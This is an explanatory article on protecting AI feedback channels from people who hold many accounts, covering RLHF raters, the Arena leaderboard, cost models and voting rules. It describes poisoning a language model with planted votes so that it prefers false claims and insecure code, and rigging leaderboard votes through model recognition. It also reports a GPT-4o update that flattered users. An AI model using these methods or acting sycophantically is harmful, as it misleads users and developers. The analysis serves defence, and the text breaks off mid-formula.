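# Proof of personhood and identity verification for people who give feedback to AI systems

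## What can someone gain by holding several rater accounts?

Developers of AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train those models partly on people's opinions of their answers. Some people are paid for these opinions, and others give them while using a product. Most of them appear to the developer as website accounts, and one person can hold several. Two kinds of checks address this. Identity verification establishes the account holder's legal identity, usually from a government document. Proof of personhood establishes that the account holder is a human with no other account in the same system, with or without learning that person's name. Both checks cost money, reduce privacy, and turn away some honest people, so the case for them depends on what a person could gain from extra accounts.

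### How people's judgments reach a model

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes a record of preference data as a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the response that a person judged better. From many such records, a developer trains a reward model, a second program that scores any response to a prompt by how likely people are to approve of it. The developer then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Two newer methods train the language model directly on the records, without a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single responses labeled with a thumbs up or down. All three methods use the label as given, and nothing in the record shows whether the person who gave it was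 careful or sincere, or had already supplied fifty other labels under different names.

Developers get some labels from paid raters, whom they often hire through data vendors. One of the better-documented vendors is Outlier, a platform owned by the US company Scale AI. *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, an investigation by the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch, is based on more than 50 in-depth interviews with contractors at Outlier and its competitors. Contractors write prompts or compare two models' answers to the same prompt, often against a timer. A British contractor who joined around December 2024 started at $15 an hour and spent about a quarter of their hours on unpaid training. Work is also scarce. A contractor in Portugal described getting emails at one in the morning about tasks that were gone by the time the contractor woke up.

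The other source of feedback is product users, who give it without pay while using a chatbot for their own ends. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT became one of the reward signals in training. The company also looks at those clicks, and at choices between side-by-side answers, when it tests a new version on a small group of users. OpenAI published the account because an April 2025 update to GPT-4o had gone wrong. The update added a reward signal based on the clicks, and the model began flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its early assessment was that several changes, including the use of user feedback, had combined to cause the problem. It mentioned no attacker. Ordinary people clicking on answers they liked had probably contributed, and verifying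 that each of them was a distinct human would not have prevented it.

Public leaderboards collect the same kind of judgment in the open. On Arena, formerly LMArena and Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, and the site then reveals the names. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the ranking comes from a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength s_i and sets the probability that i beats j at 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)). The scores are the strengths that best fit all the votes. Visitors may vote as many times as they like. Arena had collected 82 million votes by June 2026, according to Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop*, but any one model may have few. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, a model can join the leaderboard once its rating is stable, which takes at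 least 1,000 votes. Arena also shares conversation data from tests of unreleased models with the companies that make them, so activity on the site can affect training as well as rankings.

### The Sybil attack

Both channels are vulnerable to a Sybil attack, in which one actor gains influence by posing as many separate participants. The term comes from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which examined peer-to-peer networks, where computers store files or run calculations for one another without a central owner. Such networks guard against a bad machine by giving the same job to several machines, but this safeguard fails if one machine can pose as all of them.

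Douceur asked how a computer can tell whether strangers it knows only through their messages are separate participants. The computer can test them directly by demanding work that would use up one participant's resources, but an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ρ participants. If the tests don't all happen at the same time, the attacker can reuse the same resources for each test and pass as any number of participants. The computer can instead let participants it has already accepted vouch for newcomers. But if a newcomer needs only q participants to vouch for it, q colluding participants can bring in any number of invented ones.

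To prevent Sybil attacks, a system needs participants with nearly identical resources. It must also test every identity simultaneously and require more participants to vouch for each identity than there are bad participants. Douceur judged these conditions unrealistic in any large system and concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority to guarantee one identity per participant. Rating platforms clearly don't meet these conditions. For example, they don't test every account simultaneously, so someone who solves a picture puzzle to open one account can solve another five minutes later.

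Douceur's result shows that an authority is necessary, but not that having one is sufficient. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for making sure the authority gives each participant exactly one identity, and that in practice this takes a manual or in-person process. Douceur also warned about systems that rely on an authority without acknowledging it. For example, a platform that allows one account per phone number is in effect using phone companies as its authority, although they never agreed to sell each person only one number.

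### Why people want extra accounts

Much of what reporters have documented concerns pay. When tasks run out, a second account gives its holder another place in the queue. It can also increase what someone earns from bad work. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by *Inc.*, describes a Scale AI programme for training Google's systems in which contractors submitted gibberish, false information and machine-written reasoning between March 2023 and April 2024, and in many cases still got paid. Time limits what an honest contractor can earn, but the number of accounts may be the tighter limit for someone who pastes in a chatbot's answers.

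Pay also depends on where a contractor appears to live, because Outlier sets its rates by country. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* followed Facebook and WhatsApp groups that offer European and North American accounts to people in lower-wage countries. One seller offered the reporters a $70 account that supposedly earned $35 an hour. He took $100 and then demanded another $50 without handing over the account, so claims from this market need some caution.

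Bans also give people a reason to get new accounts. A man in Kenya who said he managed a team of raters told the reporters that Outlier had blocked his 40 accounts, and asked whether they had work for him. Some people with a reason to return did not set out to cheat. A contractor in India told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had suspended their account for an alleged policy breach, with $20 to $30 in earnings still unpaid, and had never given them a proper answer.

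People with these motives want their ratings to look ordinary. They harm the data as a side effect, because one person's taste counts several times or a judgment from Nairobi is recorded as Canadian. Someone who wants to steer a model or change a ranking, by contrast, cares about the ratings themselves and may be willing to work without pay.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) found that only about a thousand votes could change a model's place in a simulated Chatbot Arena, provided the attacker recognised the model's answers and consistently voted for or against it. Developers benefit from a high rank, and so do gamblers who have bet on the model. Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20* (2026) gives the rules of a bet settled by the Arena leaderboard, and DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model*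 reported about $1.95 million in trading on such bets for November 2026. LMArena has argued that its votes are high quality because voters have no payment or other outside incentive. That lack of incentive can no longer be true of every voter, although this is not evidence that anyone has manipulated the rankings for gain.

### Five things a check might establish

A platform that calls its raters "verified" could mean any of the following:

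- The account holder is human. A script that clicks on ratings fails this check. A person with six accounts passes it six times.
- The account holder is unique, with no other account in the system. A rater who opens a second account with a second email address fails, however human.
- The account holder is a particular named person. A rater who signs up with a cousin's passport fails, even if it is the only account the rater has.
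- The account holder is in the claimed country. A contractor who gives a true name but works from Nairobi at Spanish rates fails.
- The account holder did the work personally. A contractor in Toronto who passes every other check and then hands the tasks to a friend, or to a chatbot, fails.

Success at one kind of check is little evidence of success at another. Huang and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena had bot protection, limits on the rate of voting and detection of malicious users, and was adding a reCAPTCHA test and a login in 2025. They estimate that these measures make an attack substantially more expensive. Bot protection and reCAPTCHA help distinguish humans from bots, and a login ties votes to an account, but none of the measures shows that two accounts belong to two people.

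Outlier asks for far more: a phone number, an address, an identity document and tax details. A reporter for AlgorithmWatch who had Spanish residency let a contact with a Kenyan number begin an application in the reporter's assumed name. The contact connected through a residential proxy, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from a private home, in this case in Spain. Outlier's text message arrived on the Spanish phone, and the reporters stopped when the system asked for photo ID. The phone check correctly confirmed that someone held a Spanish number, but the person filling in the form was apparently in Kenya. Another contact, also in Kenya, showed the reporters a rented account, meaning one verified with a real person's identity but operated by someone else. The account was Canadian, and he said he had worked on it the week before and its owner gave him half the pay.

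The reporters asked Outlier whether it could be sure that the people who sign up are the people who do the tasks. Outlier did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it also monitors behaviour for signs of fraud. The monitoring may well catch some of these arrangements, as the 40 blocked accounts suggest, but the identity check alone cannot. A scheme that proves uniqueness without a name is also limited, because a vendor cannot use it to check whether the person earning Spanish rates is in Spain.

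### How far one account can move a model

Limiting each person to one account protects a model only if an attacker needs several, and experiments at MIT suggest that one may sometimes be enough. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who could only write prompts and vote on the model's answers. The user's prompts sometimes led the model to produce a false or harmful answer, and the user voted for that answer when it appeared. In the main tests, the researchers used KTO to train Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 items of feedback. The simulated attacker supplied 200 of these, and the other 1,800 came from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users.

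In one test, the model had to choose between a true and a false statement about an animal that does not exist. It chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the form of the attacker's prompts. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. After a third attack, the model chose insecure code in 53% of forced choices and wrote the insecure version in 60% of open-ended tasks. Its scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer watching only those scores would not have noticed a problem. Adding honest feedback did not remove the effect. With 100 malicious items among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

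Most of these figures come from forced choices, which is seldom how people use a chatbot. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented animal or the news, the attack had no visible effect with up to 5,000 items of feedback, even when 40% of them were malicious. In a preliminary run with 10,000 items, half of them malicious, the false answer appeared 16% of the time. The attack was also much weaker under DPO, at about 11% in forced choices and 5% in open answers. Hillel and colleagues call the results for DPO and KTO comparable, which seems generous. They tested small open models and acknowledge that commercial developers may have safeguards that outsiders cannot examine. The insecure code is the most worrying result because the attack also worked in open-ended use. This is probably because, as the researchers also suggest, the model could already write such code and the feedback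 only had to make it more likely to do so.

How the attack would scale to a commercial system is uncertain. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the absolute number of malicious items matters most. If so, a few hundred votes could be enough, and one real person can cast those from one genuine account. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites theoretical work which finds instead that the number of false preference pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the dataset. If that holds for commercial training, one person's votes would have little effect on a product with millions of users, and an attacker would need many accounts.

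A rule of one account per person therefore does little unless the developer also limits what each account can contribute. If a developer used at most ten ratings from any account, the 200 malicious items in the MIT experiment would take 20 accounts, and the price of an extra account would start to matter.

That still leaves up to ten bad ratings from every real person who wants to mislead. A vendor can slip questions with known answers into a paid rater's work, but as Cai and Li note, this does not suit product users, who choose their own prompts. They propose estimating each user's attentiveness, η, from the user's voting record and dropping the votes of careless users. When the product shows answers from two different models, A and B, they assume the user picks A with probability 1/2 + η(p − 1/2), where p is the share of all people who would prefer A's answer. A user with η = 0 votes at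 random, and a user with η = 1 votes as the population would. This scale does not account for a user who votes carefully on most prompts and dishonestly on a chosen few, and the filter would probably rate that user as attentive.

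## How expensive must an extra account be to deter manipulation?

An attack stops being profitable when the extra accounts it needs cost more than it earns. The number of accounts needed depends on how much the platform lets each one do. Huang and colleagues put these quantities into a formula for their simulated attack on Chatbot Arena, and the same formula works for other platforms if their own numbers are used.

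### The cost of an attack on a leaderboard

Suppose an attack takes N actions, where an action is a prompt or a vote. The platform allows each account at most m actions. The attacker pays p for each account and a for each action, and spends a fixed sum d on preparation. The total is

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × p + N × a + d

where the half-brackets mean rounding up, because nobody can buy part of an account.

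Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so an attacker must first learn to recognise the target model's answers. Huang and colleagues did this by sending many models the same prompt, collecting 50 answers from each, and training a simple classifier on the words in the answers. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier identified the target more than 95% of the time for most models. They estimated that collecting answers from 30 models would cost at most $2.20 per prompt, or $440 for 200 prompts.

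On a site with no defences, the attacker could do everything from one account at almost no cost per action, so the $440 would be nearly the whole cost. Chatbot Arena was never that open, since it had bot protection and threw out votes on answers that gave away a model's name. But a company promoting its own model could skip most of the preparation, because it can log every answer its service produces and look for a match.

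To estimate N, Huang and colleagues added a simulated attacker to 1.67 million real votes from about 477,000 users and recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 prompts. The attacker voted only when the classifier, which they assumed to be right 95% of the time, detected the target model. Moving an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro from second place to first took 696 votes and about 45,000 prompts. The attacker needs so many prompts because each battle shows two of roughly 130 models, so any one model appears about once in 65 battles. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes and 206,000 prompts. Near the bottom of the ranking, where models have fewer votes, 381 votes raised one model four places. The Arena team, which helped with the study, knew of no attempt to manipulate the real leaderboard.

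These figures are for the 2024 leaderboard. A model with many more votes today would be harder to move, but some changes may help an attacker. Arena now shows new and leading models more often. If the target appeared in one battle in ten, 696 votes would take only about 7,000 prompts. But Arena also reweights votes to correct for uneven sampling, so each vote might count for less. An outsider can't easily tell how much the more frequent appearances would help an attacker overall.

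Arena's home page offers free sign-up, and its FAQ sets one condition, that a vote counts towards the ranking only if it is cast before the models' names appear. Arena publishes no rule on who may vote and mentions no identity check, but it may well enforce limits that it does not advertise. Any outside calculation therefore has to assume values for m and p.

If the site stops each account after 100 actions, an attack of 45,000 actions needs 450 accounts. At $0.26 each, which is in the range that sellers charge for passing a phone check, the accounts cost $117, about a quarter of the preparation cost. At an assumed $50 each, they cost $22,500. The table shows how the total cost of the accounts changes with the limit on actions per account.

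| Actions allowed per account | Accounts needed | Cost at $0.26 each | Cost at $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 | $11.70 | $2,250 |
| 100 | 450 | $117 | $22,500 |
| 10 | 4,500 | $1,170 | $225,000 |

An attacker's cost depends on both the price of an account and the limit on actions per account. Making the limit ten times tighter or accounts ten times more expensive raises that cost tenfold, and doing both raises it a hundredfold. Either measure is weak alone. Without a limit, an attacker can buy one $50 account and use it for every action. If accounts are free, an attacker can get around even a limit of ten actions by opening more accounts.

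The attacker's cost depends on which actions the platform limits and over what period. If the platform counted only votes, the attacker could send 45,000 prompts and cast 696 votes with just seven accounts, which would cost $350 even at $50 each. If prompts count too, and the limit is 100 actions a day rather than 100 in total, the attack takes 450 days of account use, which could be 15 months on one account or ten days on 45. A daily limit therefore works best against someone with a deadline, such as a gambler whose bet settles at the end of the month.

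### What the other defences add

Huang and colleagues consider requiring users to log in the most effective way to raise the price of an account. If the login relies on an email address, a social media profile or a phone number, an attacker must obtain one for every account, while most honest users already have one. They also warn that people may use the site differently once they no longer feel anonymous, which would change the data even if nobody cheated.

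They suggest setting the limit at a quantile of ordinary users' activity on the site, such as the median. The median seems too strict, because about half of all honest users would reach it. The average user in the dataset cast only three or four votes, so a much higher limit, such as 100, would affect few people, although those few might be the most devoted testers.

A site can also make each action more expensive. If it requires a CAPTCHA before every vote, a puzzle meant to be easy for humans and hard for programs, the attacker has to pay a solving service each time. A stronger measure is to ignore or discount prompts that someone has already used. The attacker then has to write a new prompt and train a new classifier for every action, at about $2.20 per action. For 45,000 actions that comes to $99,000, compared with $22,500 for 450 accounts at $50 each. This measure does little against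 a company that has an obvious motive to manipulate votes and can recognise its own model without a classifier, for example by a hidden watermark in the text.

A site that detects cheats can lower the limit for them alone. Huang and colleagues tested a method that compares an account's votes with those of ordinary users and flags any pattern that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. It caught an attacker who always favoured the target and otherwise voted at random, but missed one who followed the public ranking in all other votes. The researchers then simulated a site that publishes slightly wrong scores, so that anyone who copies the ranking also copies its errors. Larger errors exposed more attackers but made the published ranking less accurate for honest readers.

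At that threshold, the method would also wrongly flag about one honest user in a hundred. It needs a series of votes from the same account to detect a pattern, so an attacker with cheap accounts can abandon each one before then. Huang and colleagues accept that no defence would stop a rich attacker who hires many real people to vote.

### The break-even price

Let G be what the attacker gains from success. The attack pays if its total cost is below G, which gives a break-even account price of

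p* = (G − N × a − d) / ⌈N/m⌉

For a gambler who stands to win $10,000 if the second-ranked model moves to first, the break-even price is about $21 per account ($9,560 / 450), assuming 450 accounts, $440 of preparation and a negligible cost per action. A price of $50 per account would deter this person, but 26 cents is far too little. The price needed would fall to just over $2 if the site allowed only ten actions per account, and rise to more than $212 if it allowed 1,000.

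An attacker who might fail should count only the expected gain. With even odds of success, the gambler's expected gain is $5,000 rather than $10,000, and the break-even price falls to about $10. A developer could gain much more. If a company valued first place at $1 million, the break-even price at 100 actions per account would be about $2,200. Any check that a free website could impose on its visitors would probably cost less than that to get around. Fear of exposure may deter the company more than the price of accounts does.

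The platform also has to consider what honest people pay. If all 477,322 users in the dataset had paid $50 to take part, they would have spent almost $24 million to raise the cost of one attack by $22,500. Most of them would have left instead. A good check requires almost no money or effort for a person's first account but a great deal for a second. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes attempts to build such a check with memory tests. Someone who came back for a second account was supposed to confuse the new test with the old one, but in studies with human subjects the tests were far too unreliable for practical use.

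### Paid raters earn the price back

Unlike the gambler, who collects once, a paid rater with an extra account collects for as long as the account lasts. An account that costs p dollars and brings in an extra w dollars an hour pays for itself after p/w hours. At $15 an hour, the British contractor's starting rate at Outlier, a $50 account takes three hours and twenty minutes to pay for itself. Counting the contractor's unpaid training lowers the rate to $11.25 and raises the time to about four and a half hours. Someone who gives half of the $15 to the account's owner needs six hours and forty minutes, which is still less than a working day.

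Here, w is the extra pay from a second account, beyond what the rater would have earned in the same hours anyway. It is zero for a rater who has plenty of well-paid work on one account, and large for one who has run out of tasks or is paid a low national rate.

If the platform closes an account after T hours of work, the break-even price is w × T. At $15 an hour and 100 hours, that is $1,500, thirty times the assumed price of $50. Charging $50 every month would not change much, since the rater would earn it back in under four hours. The vendor has more influence over T, and closing bad accounts after ten hours would lower the break-even price to $150.

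A vendor could also withhold the first weeks' pay and keep it if the account proves fraudulent, which would make each failed account more expensive. But vendors make mistakes, so some honest people would lose pay too. The contractor in India whose account Outlier suspended would have lost more under such a rule.

### Voting rules that make extra accounts pointless

Game theorists have also asked whether changing how the platform counts votes could remove the reason to cheat. Conitzer and Yokoo call a voting rule false-name-proof if nobody gains by voting under more than one identity, whatever the other voters do.

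When extra identities are free, this guarantee makes voting nearly useless. With two options, A and B, about the best rule is to choose an option if every voter picks it and flip a coin otherwise. If 100 people prefer A and one prefers B, each option wins half the time. With more than two options, the best rule is even worse. It picks two at random and applies the same procedure to them. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) proves that no rule without an element of chance can treat all options alike, never give people a reason not to vote, and be false-name-proof, even under a weaker definition of the term.

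A small price changes the picture. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, assumed that everyone's first vote is free and that each further vote costs c. They measured c as a share of what winning is worth to the voter, so c = 0.15 means that an extra vote costs 15% of the prize. The best rule in this setting gives the leading option a probability of winning equal to

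1/2 + c × (size of the lead)

up to a maximum of 1, provided that both options have at least one vote. An option that gets every vote wins outright.

Suppose an extra vote costs 15% of the prize (c = 0.15) and a contest is tied at two votes each. Under majority rule, a supporter of A could add one vote and turn an even chance into certain victory, a gain worth half the prize. Under Wagman and Conitzer's rule, the extra vote raises A's chance from 50% to 65%. That increase is worth 15% of the prize, the same as the vote's cost, so the voter gains nothing overall. A second extra vote raises the chance to 80%, again with no net gain.

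The less popular option sometimes wins, but only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2c) votes, because the rule uses chance only in those contests. With c = 0.15, that means a lead of three votes or fewer. Such narrow results become rare as the number of voters grows, and Wagman and Conitzer prove that the probability of choosing the true majority's favourite approaches 1.

How close a contest must be for the rule to use chance depends on the price of an account. For the gambler with $10,000 at stake, a $50 account gives c = 0.005, so the rule would use chance only when the lead was under 100 votes. At $0.26 an account, it would do so for any lead under about 19,000 votes, which would include many real contests. Majority rule is safe only if c is at least 0.5, or $5,000 an account for this gambler. That is far above the break-even price of $21 because the theory allows for the worst case, a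 tie that one vote would decide, whereas the simulated attacker on Chatbot Arena needed hundreds of votes.

A leaderboard is unlikely to choose its top model by lottery, but the rule still shows that a system is tempting to manipulate when one more vote can bring a large reward. A bet that pays out only if a model ranks first creates this temptation. Reward model training may create less of it, since one more label usually shifts the scores only slightly and seldom decides an outcome by itself.

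Two assumptions limit the result. The first is that attackers act alone. In the tied contest above, suppose the two supporters of A agree to cast one extra vote each. A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, so each supporter pays 15% of the prize for an expected gain of 30%. Wagman and Conitzer worked out the best rule that also withstands groups who share costs in this way. Even in very large elections, it picks the wrong winner at least 40% of the time if an extra vote costs 10% of the prize and each option has the support of at least a third of the voters. Leaderboards are vulnerable to this kind of collusion because the employees of one company or the members of a betting group share an interest in the result.

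The other assumption is that the platform knows the lowest cost at which anyone could get an extra identity. The average cost isn't enough, because if most people would have to pay $50 but one attacker already has many old SIM cards, the rule has to be based on that attacker's cost. In the journal version of the work, Wagman and Conitzer (2014) consider arbitrary costs, but someone still has to find out what those costs are.

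*Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* sets a more modest goal, which is to accept that some people hold several accounts and choose the check that makes the right result most likely. It treats the number of identities each voter holds as a random draw from a distribution that a CAPTCHA or another check can alter. The platform also needs a statistical test of whether the published result is right. This approach seems closer to the situation of most rating platforms, which know that some of their accounts are duplicates and could estimate how many.

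### Checking only some accounts

A platform can also let anyone vote and check only some voters' identities afterwards. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer (2007) worked out how few checks are enough to remove the incentive to use several identities.

Suppose 100 accounts vote and A beats B by 70 to 30. The platform asks 31 of A's voters, and no one else, to identify themselves. If 31 different people respond, A has won even if all 30 of B's votes are genuine, and the platform has checked fewer than a third of the accounts.

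Now suppose A leads by five votes to four, but one person cast three of A's votes. The platform has to check all five of A's voters. The cheat can prove an identity for only one account and must stay silent about the other two, because using the same identity twice would reveal the fraud. The platform deletes the silent accounts and starts again. B now leads by four to three, so the platform checks B's four voters, all of whom respond, and B wins. The cheat gains nothing from the extra votes. The platform had to check all nine accounts because the vote was close, and the method saves the most work when the result is clear.

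Conitzer's general condition also covers other systems. The platform must ask for identification from at least two accounts in every group that might belong to one person and would have benefited that person. A cheat can always verify one account but no more, so at least one account fails to respond. The platform then deletes that account and repeats the whole procedure on those that remain.

For a leaderboard, this suggests checking mainly the accounts whose votes could have changed the order of the models. People who voted only in lopsided contests would not have to show a document. A company that collects preference data could look for groups of accounts that push the same unusual answer and check their members before it trains on their ratings. If the raters are paid, the vendor can conveniently ask for identification before it releases their pay.

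The method relies on two assumptions that may not hold on a real platform. The first is that each person can answer for only one account, but a cheat with two willing relatives can answer for three. The second is that anyone who doesn't respond has cheated, but honest visitors to a free website may ignore a request for their passport or may have forgotten that they voted. If A leads by 51 to 49, the platform has to check 50 of A's voters. If one in ten of them ignores the message, A loses five votes and the lead, though nobody cheated. The platform would then check B's voters and probably discard some of their votes too, so the result might depend on which side's supporters were more willing to show identification.

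### An identity gate in federated learning

Every method so far addresses the number of identities. A platform could instead examine what the accounts submit and discard whatever looks malicious. One experiment compares the two approaches directly, although it uses hospital records rather than preference data.

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) studies federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without pooling patient records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own records and sends the changes to a central program, which combines them. Anyone who can register many fake hospitals can outweigh the real ones. The researchers divided 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals and trained a small model to predict which patients would die before discharge. When nobody attacked it,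 the model had about a 0.87 probability of ranking a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Defences that examine content did well as long as the fake hospitals were few. One of them takes the median of all the proposed changes, so that a few extreme proposals have no effect. But when the researchers added ten fake hospitals to the ten real ones and had the fakes train on real records with the outcomes reversed, the score under the median fell to 0.19, which means that the model tended to predict the opposite of the truth. Three other content-based defences scored between 0.11 and 0.20. A fifth, FoolsGold, discounts participants whose changes resemble one another, and it kept the score at 0.89 because the fakes all pushed the model in the same direction. When only five fakes sent random changes, each with its own added noise, the honest hospitals'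 changes resembled one another more than the fakes' did, so FoolsGold discounted the honest hospitals and the score dropped to 0.46.

The identity gate accepted changes only from hospitals that a trusted issuer, such as a licensing board, had vouched for. The score stayed at about 0.87 for every kind of fake, even when fakes made up 60% of those trying to take part. Tertulino and colleagues point out that this follows from the design, since the gate rejects a fake hospital without looking at what it sends. They also assumed that the issuer was honest and that nobody had stolen its signing key. The experiment shows that their software enforces the rule, but it did not test how hard it would be to deceive a real licensing board. Under this system, the cost of a fake identity depends on that difficulty.

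Genuine hospitals could still attack, because the gate checked only their identities. When the largest of the ten reversed the outcomes in its own records, the average score fell to 0.75, and when the two largest did so, it fell to 0.41. Adding the median after the gate brought the score back to 0.89 in both cases. This worked because the gate had kept out fake participants, so the one or two bad hospitals remained a minority, too few to control the median.

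The same combination would be harder to apply to raters. Public authorities license hospitals, so a list of legitimate participants already exists, but there is no such list of people who rate chatbots. Raters are less dangerous in one respect, since a single user among millions has far less weight than one hospital in ten. The median is the more doubtful part, because people who compare two chatbot answers often disagree in good faith. Hospitals that predict the same outcome should broadly agree, so a proposal far from the others is suspicious. Among raters, a rule that ignores outlying opinions would exclude some honest people along with the attackers.

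## How much do phone and payment checks add to the price of an account?

The 26-cent price of a phone-verified account in the leaderboard example is the average price of passing a phone check with a US number, according to an index of sellers' prices. Even a cheap US phone plan costs about $3 a month, so sellers must be spreading the cost of each number over many accounts.

### What a texted code establishes

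When someone signs up, the platform texts a short code to the phone number they give, and they enter the code. A correct code shows that they could read a message sent to that number at that moment. It doesn't show that the number is theirs, that they will still have it next week, or that they have no others.

A phone check limits accounts only if phone numbers are scarce. Most people have one or two, and a platform can refuse a number that has been used for too many accounts. Google's *Verify your account* mentions a limit on how many accounts each number can create, without giving the figure, and suggests that people who reach it use a friend's or relative's number. *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (2023) reports that when researchers opened test accounts, one number worked for two Google accounts, while Amazon required a different number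 for each account.

Internet-based phone numbers, called VoIP (Voice over Internet Protocol) numbers, are easier to get than numbers from a mobile carrier. Twilio's *Account Security Best Practices*, a guide from a company that sells phone verification, says a business can look up whether a number is mobile, landline or VoIP, and whether it is on a contract or pay-as-you-go plan. Yahoo, for example, refused VoIP numbers. The look-up doesn't show how many other numbers the same person controls.

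### What sellers charge for a code

*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in December 2025, was the first systematic study of this market. It introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of passing an SMS check in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The sellers run "SIM farms", banks of SIM cards and virtual numbers that receive codes for buyers.

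The researchers found 17 vendors and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* explains that four of these supply the index's prices at any one time, with the others in reserve. COTSI's *Methodology* adds that the averages give more weight to offers with more stock, so a few expensive listings hardly affect them.

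Between 25 July 2024 and 27 July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. Where such rules apply, a platform that checks phone numbers also benefits from the identity check required for the SIM card. But a platform that accepts numbers from any country gains little from Japan's strict rules, because an attacker can use a British number. The Russian price is out of date because vendors suspended sales of Russian verifications in September 2025, after Russia banned third-party registrations.

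Prices also depend on the platform. Verifying an account cost an average of $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and $0.12 for Amazon, but $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts display their phone numbers, so someone who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. In the month before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. A rating vendor whose pay varies by country creates a similar demand for local numbers.

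A working account can cost more than the advertised price because some verification attempts fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% of the time with another. If a buyer had to pay 26 cents for every attempt, including failures, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first provider and at most 29 cents from the second. The researchers attributed much of the difference to whether the numbers were on virtual or physical SIMs. Virtual numbers are cheap in bulk, but they often carry data that identifies their provider, and many platforms block them. A number on a physical SIM from an ordinary carrier is much harder to distinguish from a consumer's number.

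Some phone numbers are free. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) studied disposable numbers offered on public websites and found that people used them mostly to get around verification. Messages to these numbers had grown from thousands a year in 2018 to millions, and companies as large as Google and Facebook were still sending codes to them.

These prices matter to a small rating site even if no vendor has heard of it. Anton Dek, a co-leader of the Cambridge study, says that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the cost of the card on popular apps such as Facebook and then profit from the rest, so Facebook codes may have already covered that cost by the time anyone wants a code for an AI leaderboard. In an October 2025 raid on a SIM farm network in Latvia, police seized 40,000 active SIM cards, according to The Record's *SIM cards seized by Latvian state police*. TechRadar's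 *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart* puts the number of accounts linked to the network at over 49 million. That is more than 1,200 accounts for each seized card, although the network had probably used up many other cards before the raid.

COTSI includes OpenAI among the platforms it tracks, but neither its methodology nor the university's summary gives a price for any AI service. The price may not matter for feedback on ChatGPT, such as a click on the thumbs-up button, because OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* says that new accounts no longer need a phone number. OpenAI still requires one for a customer's first API key, the credential that lets a program use its models.

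### How much sharing a number saves

For *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts from merchants and examined 300,000 more that Google had disabled for abuse. The merchants charged 8.5 to 50 cents per account. Phone verification had made accounts 10 to 100 times more expensive, but the price was still low because unverified email accounts sold for only half a cent.

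The price of verified accounts then fell by 30–40%. Merchants had found a free internet phone (VoIP) service and used it with Google's rules on reusing numbers to get up to 25 accounts for each CAPTCHA they solved. In January, Google blocked the numbers they were using and allowed only one account per number for other known VoIP numbers and those of some Indian and Indonesian carriers. Prices returned to their earlier level. When the researchers bought another batch in April, the share of accounts verified through the main VoIP carrier had fallen from 80% to 12%, but merchants had already found some VoIP services that were new to the researchers.

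Blocking that carrier outright would also have blocked the 41% of its registrations that were legitimate. In the study, merchants usually had access to a number for less than an hour, while ordinary users had access for about a month. If a platform had texted a second code a week later, merchants probably could not have received it at most of their numbers. To pass repeated checks, a merchant would have to keep paying for each number instead of paying once.

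Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, work out how much an attacker saves by using one number for several accounts. Suppose a number costs K and supports m accounts, and each account has further costs of c, such as an email address and a solved CAPTCHA. An account with its own number costs K + c. If m accounts share the number, each costs

K/m + c

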